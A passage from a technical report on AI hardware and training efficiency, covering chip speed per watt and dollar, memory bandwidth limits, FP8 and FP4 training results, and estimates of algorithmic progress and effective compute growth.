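| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 139 |
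| A100, 80 GB | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 | 1.41 | 3.35 | 296 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 1,100 | 2.05 | 7.7 | 292 |

Speed rose 18-fold, while rated power rose 3.7-fold. Speed per watt therefore rose less than fivefold, doubling about every 3.6 years. Using Epoch AI's figure of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for the B300 would shorten that doubling time only slightly. The power figures are the amounts of heat that manufacturers tell customers to plan for, and actual consumption varies.

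Published trends depend on what they count. Epoch AI found that FP32 speed per watt doubled every 3.0 years in AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years for the fastest NVIDIA chip of each year, but their record includes the switch to FP16 and tensor cores. The slower rates are the relevant ones for a data centre with a fixed power supply and chips that already use tensor cores.

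Dally's test chip shows how much energy a further change of format might save. It performs 4-bit integer arithmetic with a separate scale factor for each short run of numbers, and reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with Dally's figure of 9 trillion for the H100 in 8-bit formats. However, the test chip has an area of only 0.153 square millimetres, and it achieved this efficiency at its lowest voltage, with inputs that were half zeros. According to The Next Platform, Dally warned that simply going from 8 bits to 4 makes accuracy "drop precipitously", which is why the chip needs the scale factors.

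The two groups' estimates differ less for speed per dollar than for speed alone, and in FP32 they nearly coincide:

| Yearly growth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 36% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 28% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 30% |

The NVIDIA chips improved in speed faster than the broader sample, but they also became more expensive. Their release prices rose by an average of 15 per cent a year, and the price of each year's fastest chip rose by 23 per cent a year, from $1,300 to $55,000. If prices of top chips also rose by 23 per cent a year between the V100 and the B300, FP16 speed per dollar on tensor cores grew by only about 16 per cent a year. This rough estimate uses list prices of single chips.

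An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For the chips that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.1 years, but Epoch AI suspected that this was faster because researchers had moved to better chips as their budgets grew. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. A 2019 analysis that Epoch AI cites found doubling times of 4.4 years in FP32, 3.0 in FP16 and 1.8 in FP16 with combined multiply-add instructions, so its estimates differed by a factor of more than two depending on the number format and type of instruction. The 1.8-year figure was based on only nine data points.

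Prices are also the least reliable part of the specifications. NVIDIA often publishes no official price for its top chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues left a third of their chips out of the per-dollar analysis for lack of data. Even an accurate price includes the manufacturer's profit, so it may rise with demand even when the chip costs no more to make.

### The memory bottleneck

A chip can use its arithmetic circuits only if numbers reach them fast enough. Most of the numbers are in the chip's main memory, outside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which they can move between the two. Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it doubled every 3.4 years for all NVIDIA data-centre chips and every 2.7 years for the fastest ones. Epoch AI finds a doubling time of about 4 years for AI chips generally. Bandwidth would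 have grown even more slowly without high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA introduced in 2016 and which more than doubled its chips' bandwidth from the previous generation.

The ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory read speed determines how much arithmetic a program must do on each byte to keep all the circuits busy. NVIDIA's first data-centre chip, in 2007, could perform 4.5 FLOP in the time it took to read one byte. The V100 could perform 139, and the B300 can perform 292.

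Large matrix multiplications meet this requirement easily. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. In FP16, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6n² bytes, because there are 3n² numbers of two bytes each. The work per byte is therefore

2n³ / 6n² = n/3

which means that the B300 needs matrices with at least 876 rows and columns to reach its peak speed, while about 420 were enough for the V100. Training usually involves matrices with thousands of rows. But it also includes many smaller steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, which do less than one FLOP per byte and gain nothing from faster tensor cores.

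Inference often falls much further short of a chip's peak speed. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses for each new token, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each. In FP16 that is 2 FLOP for 2 bytes, so the B300 would reach about 0.3 per cent of its peak speed. Serving several hundred users at once mostly solves this problem for the parameters, because the chip can read each one once and use it for every user. The peak inference speeds in Dally's chart are therefore hard to reach outside large, busy services.

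Memory also uses most of the energy when a chip doesn't reuse its data. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, as much as 173 FP32 multiplications or 3,200 multiplications of 8-bit integers. This gap widens as arithmetic takes less energy. Designers therefore keep data in small memories close to the arithmetic circuits, where a read takes only about 5 picojoules.

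Shorter number formats save memory bandwidth as well as speeding up arithmetic. A chip can read almost four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, with the shortfall due to the scale factors it must also read. When memory bandwidth limits inference, FP4 offers only this nearly fourfold gain, and the B300's extra FP4 circuits make no difference. Once formats stop getting shorter, the speed of such inference can grow only as fast as memory bandwidth.

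Training runs that use many chips are similarly limited by the connections between the chips. The bandwidth of PCI Express, the standard connection inside computers, doubled only every six years on AI chips, from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. NVIDIA's own connection carries 900 gigabytes per second on the H100, but this is only about a quarter of the bandwidth of the chip's memory.

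## Training experiments with fewer bits per number

NVIDIA's B300 is 6.2 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, but a developer gains from this speed only if training with coarser numbers still produces a good model. To test this, researchers train the same model in a short format and in a longer one and compare the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. The loss gap is the percentage by which the loss is higher in the short format.

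### What goes wrong

Number formats with fewer bits can cause problems at every stage of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. The backward pass then computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter, or weight, would affect the loss. Finally, the training software uses the gradients to adjust the weights slightly.

Rounding can erase small changes to a weight. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 and rounding to the nearest BF16 number gives 1 again. A thousand such steps should double the weight but leave it unchanged. The remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, add the changes there, and make a fresh 16-bit copy for each round of multiplications. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), master weights matter most in long runs with small steps.

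Numbers can also fall outside a format's range. FP16 has no positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so smaller gradients become zero. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor. The software then divides the gradients by this factor before it changes the weights. In an example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer became zero without scaling, and over a third still became zero with a factor of 65,536. Too large a factor pushes other gradients past FP16's maximum of 65,504, so the software usually raises the factor until a value overflows and then lowers it. BF16 has the range of FP32 and doesn't need loss scaling.

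Rounding to the nearest value can also push many gradients in the same direction, and these errors add up over a long run. Stochastic rounding prevents this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. For example, it rounds 1.2 up to FP4's 1.5 in 40 per cent of cases and down to 1 in the rest. However, the typical error is larger than with rounding to the nearest value.

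### Rounding a block by hand

FP4 also needs a scale for each block of numbers. In MXFP4, where the scale must be a power of two, the invented machine's readings of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 140 became 16, 16, 32, 64 and 128. NVFP4 stores the scale in FP8, which allows a closer fit. The procedure in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the following, leaving out a further scale for the whole matrix:

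1. Divide the largest reading by 6, the largest FP4 value: 140/6 = 23.3.
2. Round this to the nearest FP8 value, which is 24.
3. Divide all five readings by 24: 0.42, 0.83, 1.67, 3.33 and 5.83.
4. Round each to the nearest FP4 value: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 6.
5. Multiply by 24: 12, 24, 36, 72 and 144.

The worst error is now 20 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in MXFP4.

A single very large number can still erase the smaller numbers in its block. If the block also contained 1,400, the scale would rise to 240, and 10, 20 and 40 would all become zero. Stochastic rounding would turn the 40 into 120 a third of the time and into 0 otherwise, which averages 40. Another remedy, the Hadamard transform, mixes neighbouring numbers before rounding. It turns one value of 1,400 among fifteen zeros into sixteen values of plus or minus 350. If the software applies matching transforms to both matrices in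 a multiplication, the transforms cancel out in the product, apart from rounding error.

### From 32 bits to 8

*Mixed Precision Training* (2017) combined three safeguards: master weights, loss scaling, and adding up FP16 products in FP32. Networks trained this way matched the accuracy of FP32 training and used about half the memory. In one test without master weights, accuracy fell by 80 per cent relative to FP32.

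Developers then moved to 8 bits. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) reviews two systems that used 8-bit integers. SwitchBack kept one of the three matrix multiplications in each layer at 16 bits and made training 13 to 25 per cent faster, with accuracy within 0.1 per cent of full precision. JetFire used 8 bits for all three and made training about 40 per cent faster. Both speedups are well below the factor of two that halving the bits might suggest.

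The best-known FP8 model is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 only on two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens, and reported loss gaps below 0.25 per cent.

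### Low precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a general rule. They trained 465 language models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They fitted

L = A · N_eff^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E, with N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and P the number of bits. The other letters are fitted constants. The bracket appears three times because rounding affects the weights, the intermediate results and the attention mechanism, which links each token to earlier ones. In this model, training with fewer bits has the same effect as training a smaller model at full precision.

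Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of training is proportional to N · D · P. The best precision is therefore the one that gives the most effective parameters per unit of cost, which means maximizing (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = 1 + 3x, where x = P/γ, and the solution is x ≈ 1.9. They put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits, which implies a γ of about 4. With γ = 4, the formula gives:

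| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Cost relative to 16 bits | Effective parameters per unit of cost, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1/2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1/4 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 1/8 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1% | 1/16 | 0.18 |

At 4 bits, a model would need about four times as many parameters to make up for the rounding. Kumar and colleagues concluded that developers might have to stop lowering precision before going below 4 bits. In tests on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the optimum was again near 7 or 8 bits.

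However, the optimum depends on the chip. On the B300, FP8 is about twice as fast as BF16, and FP4 is about six times as fast. Multiplying speed by the effective share gives 1.3 for FP8 and 1.5 for FP4, so 4 bits would be best even with this penalty. Kumar and colleagues also rounded numbers only in the forward pass and fitted their law to integer formats.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the law's predictions differed significantly from actual results at low precision. It also reports that training at low precision beyond a certain number of tokens makes the model worse. This limit is higher with more parameters, more bits or smaller blocks.

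### Training in FP4

Early in 2025, *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* reported that FP4 training reached nearly the same loss as BF16 training for models with 1.3, 7 and 13 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens. Castro and colleagues then developed Quartet, which uses MXFP4 for all three matrix multiplications in each linear layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Linear layers do most of a model's arithmetic.

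The Quartet paper fitted its scaling law to models with 30 to 200 million parameters, trained on 25 to 800 tokens per parameter, and treated FP8 as lossless. It estimates that Quartet's forward pass makes a model perform as if it had 0.64 times as many parameters, and that its backward pass makes the model perform as if it had seen 0.94 times as many tokens. For a drop from 8 bits to 4, the formula of Kumar and colleagues, with γ = 4, gives a parameter factor of 0.39. The penalty for low precision therefore depends heavily on the training method, and researchers have already reduced it.

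In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a much larger model, with 12 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. The loss gap stayed below 1 per cent for most of the run, then widened to slightly more than 1.5 per cent as training took smaller steps towards the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62. The FP4 model was ahead on mathematics and almost 3 points behind on programming.

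The recipe used Hadamard transforms and stochastic rounding for the gradients, and kept 16 per cent of the linear layers in BF16 and the master weights in FP32. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. The final layers were the most sensitive. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) later improved on this recipe in models with up to 7 billion parameters, reducing the gap from 0.94 to 0.59 per cent in one comparison.

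In 2026 NVIDIA used NVFP4 for complete products. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion per token. By the end of training, 7 per cent of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens, and switching to BF16 removed the excess.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest FP4 training run known to NVIDIA, which produced a model with 550 billion parameters. Training a second version in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and compared their losses with those of the FP4 run. The gap averaged less than 0.4 per cent. Because the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in FP4, the test shows how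 much a model can quickly recover, and a model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better. The smallest gap, 0.03 per cent, came from the copy taken at 16 trillion tokens, but training was diverging in both formats. Since switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, FP4 rounding in the later steps probably did not sustain it.

In the most recent comparison, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined NVIDIA's recipe with a better choice of block scales and a new method for unbiased gradients, taken from Quartet II, the successor to Quartet. This reduced the loss gap by 0.24 percentage points in one model and 0.36 in another. Repeated runs of the older recipe differed by less than 0.07 per cent, so the reductions are unlikely to be due to chance.

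| Experiment | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | about 1.5% |
| The same, smaller model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% (MXFP4: 2.5%) |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | no full comparison | unknown |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | copies continued in BF16 | below 0.4% |
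| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 0.81% |

### One-bit models and inference

Some models use even fewer bits, but mainly to make inference more efficient. Microsoft researchers introduced BitNet in 2023 with weights limited to −1 or 1. A 2024 version also allowed 0, so each weight takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. With 3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it roughly matched an FP16 model. But BitNet keeps higher-precision weights during training and rounds them for each forward pass. Kumar and colleagues point out that rounding only the weights saves no training compute, because current chips require both inputs of a multiplication to be in the same format, and the other input has more bits.

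*QuEST* (2025) rounded both weights and intermediate results, and training remained stable even at 1 bit. The best balance between model size and loss was at about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models each extra bit as adding less than the one before, so removing the last few remaining bits does the most damage. QuEST shortens numbers only in the forward pass, which is about a third of training compute, so even an infinitely fast forward pass would make training only 1.5 times as fast.

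Inference tolerates low precision better than training does because it has no gradients, so good 4-bit inference is no evidence that 4-bit training works. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of a finished model. Both solved 52.2 per cent of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the score fell from 24.4 per cent in BF16 to 22.1 per cent in NVFP4. Kumar and colleagues found that beyond a certain amount of data, more training made a model worse if it was rounded afterwards.

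### From speed to net gain

Chip specifications overstate the gain from FP4 in two ways. Work left in higher precision does not speed up, and the developer may need extra training to reach the same loss. Relative to a run entirely in BF16, the running time is

T = o + (1 − o) · (h + (1 − h)/s)

where o is the share of BF16 running time spent outside the linear layers, h is the share of linear layers that stay in BF16, and s is the speedup of the rest. The net gain of FP4 over FP8 is then

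net gain = T(FP8) / (T(FP4) × extra training)

The FP4 version of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model kept 16 per cent of its linear layers in BF16, and the FP8 version kept about 5 per cent. NVIDIA lists peak speeds for FP8 of twice the BF16 speed, and for FP4 of four times the BF16 speed on its GB200 systems and six times on the GB300, which contains the B300. It did not publish running times. If other work takes 20 per cent of the BF16 running time, T is 0.62 for FP8, and for FP4 it is 0.496 on the GB200 and 0.44 on the GB300. FP4 training is then 1.25 times as fast as FP8 training on the GB200 and 1.41 times as fast on the GB300, although FP4's peak speed is two or three times that of FP8.

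In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter experiment, MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, a difference of about one percentage point. If closing each point multiplies the training needed by the same factor, closing a gap of 1.5 points takes roughly 1.36^1.5, or 1.59, times as much training.

| Training method | Speed relative to FP8 (GB200, GB300) | Extra training | Net gain over FP8 (GB200, GB300) |
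|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 recipe throughout, 1.5% gap | 1.25, 1.41 | 1.59 times | 0.79, 0.89 |
| NVFP4 recipe, then BF16 for the last 18% of training | 1.06, 1.15 | none | 1.06, 1.15 |
| NVFP4 recipe throughout, 0.4% gap | 1.25, 1.41 | 1.13 times | 1.11, 1.25 |

In the top row, FP4 is worse than FP8. The middle row is the most reliable because it needs no estimate of extra training. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 for the last 18 per cent of the run made the loss match that of FP8. The bottom row uses the gap from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which may be too favourable. If the top row is left out, going from 8 bits to 4 gives a gain of roughly 5 to 25 per cent.

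Quartet supports the same conclusion. It reports training up to about 1.8 times as fast as with FP8. Matching FP8's loss would take 1/(0.64 × 0.94), or 1.66, times as much compute, which leaves a gain of at most about 8 per cent. The speedup is for the layers of a transformer block, the repeating unit of these models. If 10 per cent of the FP8 running time were spent outside these layers, the gain would vanish.

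A developer who switches directly from BF16 gains more. With the 0.4 per cent gap, FP4 on the GB300 gives a net gain of about a factor of 2. This equals two years of chip progress at a two-year doubling time, compared with the five years calculated from peak speeds. Even a 25 per cent further gain from switching from FP8 to FP4 equals only about seven weeks of growth in training compute at fivefold a year.

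Developers who care only about benchmark scores, which barely differed for the 12-billion-parameter model, could use the full speedup of 1.25 or 1.41 without adjusting for extra training. But the scores are too noisy to show that a higher loss does no harm. When Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, its MMLU-Pro scores varied by almost 10 per cent.

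### Three halvings

The number of bits can be halved only three times from 8, to 4, 2 and 1, and NVIDIA has already made the first of these halvings. The number of bits is one of the few quantities in computing whose limit forecasters know in advance, just as they know that no more than 100 per cent of households can own a telephone. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits, the three halvings together can increase speed by a factor of at most 8.

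The gain in running time levels off sooner. If the share of work in BF16 stayed as it was in the GB200 calculation and shorter numbers did no harm, going from 4 bits to 2 would make training 1.20 times as fast, and going from 2 bits to 1 would make it another 1.11 times as fast. Even infinitely fast arithmetic in the FP4 layers would make training only 1.5 times as fast.

Moving the remaining linear layers from BF16 to FP4 would give a factor of 1.24, slightly more than the next halving would. Nobody has yet made this work in a long training run of a large model. When Agrusa and colleagues tried it with their improved recipe, training of the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

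Better formats can bring gains without another halving of the bits per number. NVFP4 uses only a quarter of a bit more per number than MXFP4, yet reached the same loss with about a quarter fewer tokens. At the same conversion rate from percentage points of loss to training, the 0.36-point improvement that Agrusa and colleagues achieved is equivalent to about 12 per cent more training. These gains are also limited, because a format can at best eliminate the loss gap. For the 12-billion-parameter model, closing the whole gap would be equivalent to about 1.6 times as much training.

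Sparsity is a stronger objection. The structured sparsity in NVIDIA's chips can double peak speed, but only once, and it is hard to use in training because the software must choose what to skip while the weights are still changing. Castro and colleagues tested a 4-bit method that uses sparsity in the backward pass, and it became unstable in runs of more than 50 tokens per parameter.

Models such as Nemotron 3 Ultra use a different kind of sparsity, called mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many groups of parameters. Ultra uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, and there is no fixed limit on how many more times designers can halve that fraction. This reduces the number of operations instead of making each one cheaper, so the accounting identity counts it as algorithmic efficiency. It could keep effective compute growing after number formats stop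 getting shorter, but it doesn't increase the number of times those formats can still be halved.

### What small trials miss

Most experiments with short formats are far smaller than the largest training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 26 billion tokens. Training at both limits would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the parameters used for each token, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 75 times that.

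The method that does best in a small or short trial can do worse in a larger or longer one. In the experiments of Agrusa and colleagues, the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Castro and colleagues found that rounding gradients to the nearest value could be better in short runs, but stochastic rounding was better in runs longer than about 400 tokens per parameter. NVIDIA saw no difference between Hadamard transforms of several sizes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, but the smallest transform made its 12-billion-parameter model worse.

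NVIDIA measured a smaller gap between FP4 and BF16 for Nemotron 3 Ultra than for its smaller models, although the test was different. Rounding may affect larger models less, or the BF16 copies may not have trained long enough for the gap to widen. Only a full training run in each format could settle this, and at the largest scale that would take more computing time than FP4 saves.

NVIDIA, which sells the chips, also ran most of the large experiments. It has also published unfavourable results, including the divergences and the 1.5 per cent gap, and its comparison runs make its claims easier to check than a specification sheet would. The leading developers of closed models rarely disclose which number formats they use.

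Nearly all the evidence on FP4 training concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Agrusa and colleagues did not test later stages such as reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing share of training compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes FP32 master weights as essential for reinforcement learning but not for short training runs on example answers. If reinforcement learning is also less tolerant of FP4, the format will contribute less overall than the pretraining results suggest.

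## Statistical estimates of algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Shorter number formats reduce the resources each operation needs, while better training methods reduce the number of operations a model needs. Specification sheets don't list the gain from training methods, so researchers estimate it by comparing the physical compute used to train older and newer models that perform equally well.

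### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much training compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They trained the networks, mostly from public code, to AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1 per cent on a standard set of photographs. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

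GoogLeNet, an early successor, needed 11 times fewer passes through the photographs, which more than made up for using 2.6 times as many operations per pass. EfficientNet, the best network of 2019, reduced both, needing 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass.

The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* adds that the choice of target matters. Better methods seem to contribute little if old networks can reach the target with slightly more compute, and nearly everything if the target is hard.

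Hernandez and Brown also made an early estimate of effective compute. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying this by a 25-fold efficiency gain gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

### A loss equation with a time term

Ho and colleagues replaced the single target with a regression over many language models. They gathered test results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and 231 of the models had enough detail to use. These models date from 2012 to 2023, and the tests measure how well they predict text from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank collection.

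Their starting point was a scaling law in which the loss falls as the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, increase. They let both terms shrink with time as well:

L = A · N^(−α) · e^(−at) + B · D^(−β) · e^(−bt)

Here t is the publication date in years, and the other letters are fitted constants. The factor e^(−at) has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(at/α), so better methods make the "effective parameters" grow at a rate of a/α a year. Effective data grow at a rate of b/β. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The published values give:

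- a/α = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06
- b/β = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90
- halving time = ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the data and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (median), with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a fall by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

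The data determine the sum of the two rates much better than either rate alone. The intervals for a and b both include zero, and resampled datasets that give a high estimate of one rate tend to give a low estimate of the other. The equation therefore can't show that almost all the progress was in the use of data, although the fitted values suggest it.

Other approaches gave similar results. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested them by predicting each model's loss from the remaining models. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A simpler method, finding later models that matched the language models GPT-2, Gopher and Megatron-LM, gave halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months respectively.

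A larger number often quoted from the same study, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, is an extrapolation. Ten years of halving every 8.4 months gives a factor of 20,000, but nine years gives only 7,400, and no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Multiplied by the roughly millionfold growth in physical compute, the 22,000-fold gain implies a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

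### Efficiency as a remainder

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided the ceiling on single benchmarks by combining 38 of them into one scale of capability, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. The slope k measures how much capability extra compute buys. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year.

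In this method, efficiency is whatever growth remains after subtracting the effect of compute. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year. With the methods held fixed, that would have required compute to grow by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year, which is therefore the growth in effective compute. The published figures imply that physical compute grew about 4.5-fold, and dividing by this leaves the efficiency gain:

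| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models together | 0.22 | 12 times | 2.7 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16 times | 3.5 times |
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 21 times | 4.7 times |
| Average of the three Llama generations | 0.168 | 26 times | 5.9 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98 times | 22 times |

Since k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the result greatly. Each Llama generation contributed only four models, and Ho, Denain and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. They distrust the estimate from Llama 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate in the top row is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them counts some of the improvement from methods as an effect of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood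 driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### Sixty times a year

The highest prominent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. For each level of the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, gives a factor of about 60 a year, and the median slope gives 16. The forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

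The estimates of 3 and 60 differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can reproduce an old capability with less compute. They can use smaller models and learn from the outputs of larger ones, neither of which necessarily helps anyone extend the frontier. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, while the 2024 regression covers only pretraining. Post-training matters a great deal in these years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer, which a measure of training compute does not include.

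The rest of the gap comes from the data and how researchers average them. Ho, Denain and colleagues also applied the catch-up approach to their own capability scale and found yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of 10, compared with MIRI's median of 16. The two highest capability levels gave only 2. Comparing models released close together can give absurd results. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, a year. Later models may also score better because developers tuned them to the benchmarks or because the questions had leaked into their training data.

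| Study | What stays fixed | Models from | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | accuracy on photographs | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | loss on text | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | capability, leading models | 2023 to 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | index score, catch-up | 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 times |

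Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives it as 3 to 60. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds much less progress. In its data, methods shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the shared methods account for 19 per cent of the combined growth, compared with 42 per cent in the 22-billion-fold estimate. But the paper counts the advantages of individual developers separately, and these change the compute needed for the same capability by up to 61-fold. A study that did not separate them would count some of those differences as progress over time.

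Several estimates cluster around a factor of 3 or 4 a year, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One measures pretraining compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a given capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, but this also reflects cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and training small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. After adjusting for hardware, the paper finds a rate close to that of pretraining, though it notes that this estimate uses only two benchmarks and a small set of open models.

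### Fifteen or thirty times a year

With training compute growing fivefold a year, a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year, doubling every 3.1 months. A sixfold gain makes it grow 30-fold, doubling every 2.4 months. The 2024 study's interval for the annual efficiency gain, 1.8 to 6.3, includes both values, so they are statistically hard to distinguish.

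The choice of efficiency estimate matters more over longer periods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that physical compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if its trend continued. With five years of efficiency gains as well, effective compute would grow about 730,000-fold if efficiency tripled each year, or 23 million-fold if it rose sixfold each year.

Multiplying the fivefold growth by MIRI's factor of 60 would be a mistake. The factor measures how much less compute is needed to reach an existing capability, and nobody has shown that the largest training runs gain as much from the same methods. It is more relevant to the question in *The Closing Window* of how soon small, unmonitored clusters could train a model that now requires a large cluster.

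### Methods that help only at large scale

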